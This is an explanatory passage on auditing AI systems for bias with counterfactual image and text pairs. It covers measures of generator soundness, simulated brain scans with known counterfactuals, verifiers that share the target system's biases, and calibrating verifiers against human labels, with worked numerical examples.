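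An auditor who generates many pairs and examines only those with different outputs, or "flips", makes a similar selection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are faulty, and 60 percent of the faulty pairs flip, compared with 4 percent of the sound ones. Then 30 flips come from faulty pairs and 38 from sound ones, so faulty pairs are 5 percent of all pairs but 44 percent of the flips. A random sample of all pairs would show a fault rate of only about 5 percent, so the auditor should also check a sample of the flips.

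### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

An auditor can also test the generator itself before using it. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three measures from rules that counterfactuals obey in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let x be an image, a its current attributes and a* the requested ones. The generator's output is g(x, a, a*), and d is a distance between two images, such as the total difference in their pixel values.

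- Composition: a request for the attributes that the image already has should change nothing. The error is d(x, g(x, a, a)).
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and changing it back should return the original. The error is d(x, g(g(x, a, a*), a*, a)).
- Effectiveness: the output should have the requested attributes. The measure is how often C(g(x, a, a*)) = a*, where C is a classifier that reads the attribute from the image. For attributes on a continuous scale, it is the average error instead.

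Monteiro and colleagues call the classifier C a pseudo-oracle because it stands in for an oracle that would always give the true value. For the doctor's portrait, the auditor would ask the editor to make the woman look like a woman, then to turn her into a man and back, and finally use a classifier to label the gender of the male version. The composition test makes the same edit as a no-change placebo does, but measures how much the picture changes instead of how the target system responds.

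An editor that always returns its input scores perfectly on the first two measures. If g(x, a, a*) = x for every request, both errors are d(x, x) = 0. Monteiro and colleagues included such a "generator" in a test on coloured handwritten digits, in which the others had to turn one digit into another:

| Generator | Composition error | Reversibility error | Correct digit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
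| Returns its input | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5% |
| Ignores its input and draws a new digit | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% |

With ten digits, 10.5 percent is about what guessing would give. The second generator, by contrast, almost always produces the right digit but keeps nothing else from the source picture. An auditor therefore needs to use effectiveness together with at least one of the other measures.

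Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, explain that a generative model trained only to reproduce its input can learn to ignore the requested attribute. Training does not penalise this because the data never include the same item with the attribute changed.

Even when a generator does respond, improving its score on one measure can worsen its score on another. On celebrity faces, Monteiro and colleagues compared a model that kept all 42 layers of information about the source picture with one that kept only 8. Keeping only 8 raised the effectiveness score for smiling from 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but increased the composition error from 3.7 to 20.9. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three measures for diffusion models and describes a similar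 trade-off between carrying out the edit and preserving the person's identity.

Repeating the composition test shows whether small errors build up. After ten requests for no change, the autoencoder's error grew from 6.0 to 17.4, close to the 19.0 of the generator that ignores its input. Auditors who rewrite every item twice, as in RATE, can use this test to check whether the second rewrite adds its own traces.

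### Perfect scores with a confound

A generator can score perfectly on all three measures and still confound an audit. For example, an editor might add a smile whenever it changes a woman into a man and remove the smile when it changes him back. It would change nothing when the person already has the requested gender, it would reverse its own edits exactly, and the gender classifier would assign the requested gender after every edit. But every man it made from a woman would smile, so the audit could not separate the effect of gender from the effect of smiling.

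The theory allows this because the three rules hold in every causal model, including one in which being a man causes people to smile. In that model, adding the smile would be correct. An auditor can't use the rules to determine which causal model is the right one.

Monteiro and colleagues partly close this gap by running a classifier for every listed attribute after each edit. When they changed the digit, they also measured the error in its colour. Like the specificity requirement, this check detects the smiles only if smiling is on the list.

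Reversibility can also be too strict. When an editor shortens a woman's hair to make her look like a man, the male portrait no longer shows how long her hair was. If reversing the edit gives her shoulder-length hair instead of her original waist-length hair, the editor scores poorly despite producing a plausible result. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that the measure makes sense only when the original can in principle be recovered, and that this is hard to establish for real images.

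### Brain scans with known counterfactuals

All these measures are substitutes for comparing the edited picture with the true counterfactual, which normally doesn't exist. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) created a case in which it does. They simulated brain scans of 2,002 people, each with an individual brain shape, by deforming a template. They produced two versions of each scan, identical except that one had a small deformation in one region.

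They trained two generators, MACAW and HVAE, to add the deformation to a scan without it. A pseudo-oracle trained on the simulated scans detected the deformation in all of the true counterfactuals, 98.0 percent of MACAW's images, and 83.9 percent of HVAE's.

Stanley and colleagues then compared each generated picture with the true one. Let z be the true change, which is the scan with the deformation minus the scan without it, pixel by pixel. Let z̃ be the change that the generator made. They calculate

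E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖² and A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²).

The effectiveness E is the share of the true change that the generator made, so 1 is ideal. The amplification A is the size of whatever else it changed, so 0 is ideal. The dot product z̃ · z multiplies the two changes pixel by pixel and adds the results, and ‖z‖ is the length of z.

For example, suppose two pixels have brightness (10, 10) in the original and (13, 14) in the true counterfactual. Then z = (3, 4), and ‖z‖² = 9 + 16 = 25.

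| Generated picture | Change z̃ | z̃ · z | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 14) | (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (11.5, 12) | (1.5, 2) | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (17, 11) | (7, 1) | 25 | 1 | 5 |

The first picture is exactly right, the second is unchanged, and the third has half of the intended change. The fourth has the whole intended change plus a large unintended one. Its A is √(50 − 25) = 5.

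*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how some testers judge whether an altered input is still valid by its distance from the original. That measure would rank the unchanged picture first. A pseudo-oracle might accept both the first and fourth pictures, since it checks only for the target attribute.

On the simulated scans, HVAE scored better than MACAW on both E and A. HVAE's pictures mostly had an E close to 1, while MACAW's had a wider range of E and a higher A. In one example, MACAW had an E of 0.895 and an A of 2.24, against 0.994 and 1.31 for HVAE. The pseudo-oracle classified both pictures as containing the deformation with near certainty, although a map of the differences showed that MACAW had altered the whole brain.

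The pseudo-oracle was not trained to detect the changes elsewhere, so missing them is not a flaw. Its rejection of HVAE pictures with an E near 1 is more worrying, and Stanley and colleagues do not establish the cause. The classifier may have responded to a generation artefact, or the pictures may have lacked some faint detail that adds little to E but affects a classifier's output. In the second case, a target system might miss the deformation too, so a good E alone would not make the pictures suitable for an audit.

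The formulas also rely on unintended changes being at right angles to the intended one, which is not always true. Suppose a generator makes exactly the right change but also brightens both pixels by 1. Then z̃ = (4, 5), E = 1.28 and A = 0.2. The generator seems to have exaggerated the deformation by 28 percent and done almost nothing else, although its only error was the brightening. The auditor can still tell that the picture is wrong, because only an exact match gives an E of 1 and an A of 0.

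Stanley and colleagues tested one local deformation in simulated scans, which is much simpler than a change of perceived gender. They suggest using the same formulas where real pairs exist, for example when researchers scan the same person on several machines. For portraits, an auditor could use photographs of the same people with and without glasses. No such photographs exist for gender or race, so the auditor has to hope that an editor that handles glasses well also handles gender and race well.

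### When the verifier shares the bias

Without true counterfactuals, the auditor needs a verifier to check the generated ones. The verifier can share weaknesses with the generator or the target system, and it then misses the errors those weaknesses cause.

Shared training data is one source of this problem. In one version of their experiment, Monteiro and colleagues used training pictures in which each digit usually had its own colour, so a pseudo-oracle could partly rely on colour to identify digits. It identified 90.7 percent of digits correctly on unbiased test pictures, compared with 99.2 percent for one trained on unbiased data. Resampling the training pictures so that colour and digit were unrelated raised this to 96.7 percent. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so a biased pseudo-oracle may still be good enough to choose between generators. But a gender classifier that relies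 on lipstick would accept an edit that added only lipstick as a change of gender.

Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators trained on the same pictures as the target classifier. The validators agreed with people 78 percent of the time. They rejected nearly two-thirds of the digits altered by one tool, mainly because the backgrounds were no longer completely black, even though people could read the digits. On ordinary photographs, they accepted everything, including pictures that people saw as a jumble of parts. In an audit of gender classifiers, a validator like these could remove the images of long-haired men, just as a realism filter can.

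A related problem is that a verifier of the same type as the target system can discard the pairs on which the target fails. Suppose a face recognition system fails to match 100 of 1,000 valid pairs, each showing the same person in both pictures. The auditor checks the pairs with another face recognition model, which wrongly rejects 80 of them, including 60 of those 100. The audit then finds 40 failures among the remaining 920 pairs, an error rate of 4.3 percent instead of 10. If the two models share more errors on Black women than on White men, the audit will also understate the gap in error rates between those groups.

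Ramesh and colleagues left face recognition models out of their verification for this reason. They adjusted the editing methods by hand until the person stayed recognisable, then checked the results with a survey. SocialCounterfactuals lacked this safeguard because Howard and colleagues audited CLIP with pictures that CLIP had filtered. Pictures in which CLIP misclassified the person's gender were therefore unlikely to reach the audit.

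The model that generates the tests can also be one of the systems being tested. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 for the more complex rewriting and also tested it, which they acknowledge may have biased the results. Hermes 2 failed more often than GPT-4 (21 percent versus 14 percent), but it may be a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing the tests helped it.

Adding verifiers from other model families helps only if their errors differ. Suppose two verifiers each miss 10 percent of faulty pairs, and the auditor accepts a pair only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of the faulty pairs will get through. If they miss the same pairs, 10 percent will, the same as with one verifier. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so the actual rate is probably between 1 and 10 percent.

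### Calibrating a verifier with human labels

An auditor can test a verifier on items that people have labelled. Ramesh and colleagues did this for each of their 160 combinations of attribute and group. They had people label five faces with the attribute and five without, then chose whichever of their three vision-language models agreed with the labels most often. If none reached 80 percent agreement, they added worked examples to the prompt. This brought every combination to at least 80 percent except skin tone in East Asian women, which stayed at 46.7 percent.

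A test on ten faces can reveal that a verifier is very bad, but it is too small to measure how accurate a good one is. A model that labels eight of ten correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Choosing the best of three models on the same ten faces also makes the winner look better than it is. To estimate an accuracy of around 90 percent to within 5 points, an auditor needs about 140 labelled items for each group.

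With a larger set of labelled pairs, the auditor can estimate how many faulty pairs remain. If the verifier accepts a share v of sound pairs and a share u of faulty ones, and accepts a share q of all pairs in the audit, then

share of sound pairs = (q − u) / (v − u).

Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of all pairs and 95 percent of sound pairs for both Black and White doctors, but accepts 30 percent of faulty pairs for White doctors and 60 percent for Black doctors. The formula gives 77 percent sound pairs for White doctors and 57 percent for Black doctors. Among the accepted pairs, about 9 percent are faulty for White doctors and 32 percent for Black doctors. The auditor can't detect this difference from the equal acceptance rates, and so has to calibrate the verifier separately for each group.
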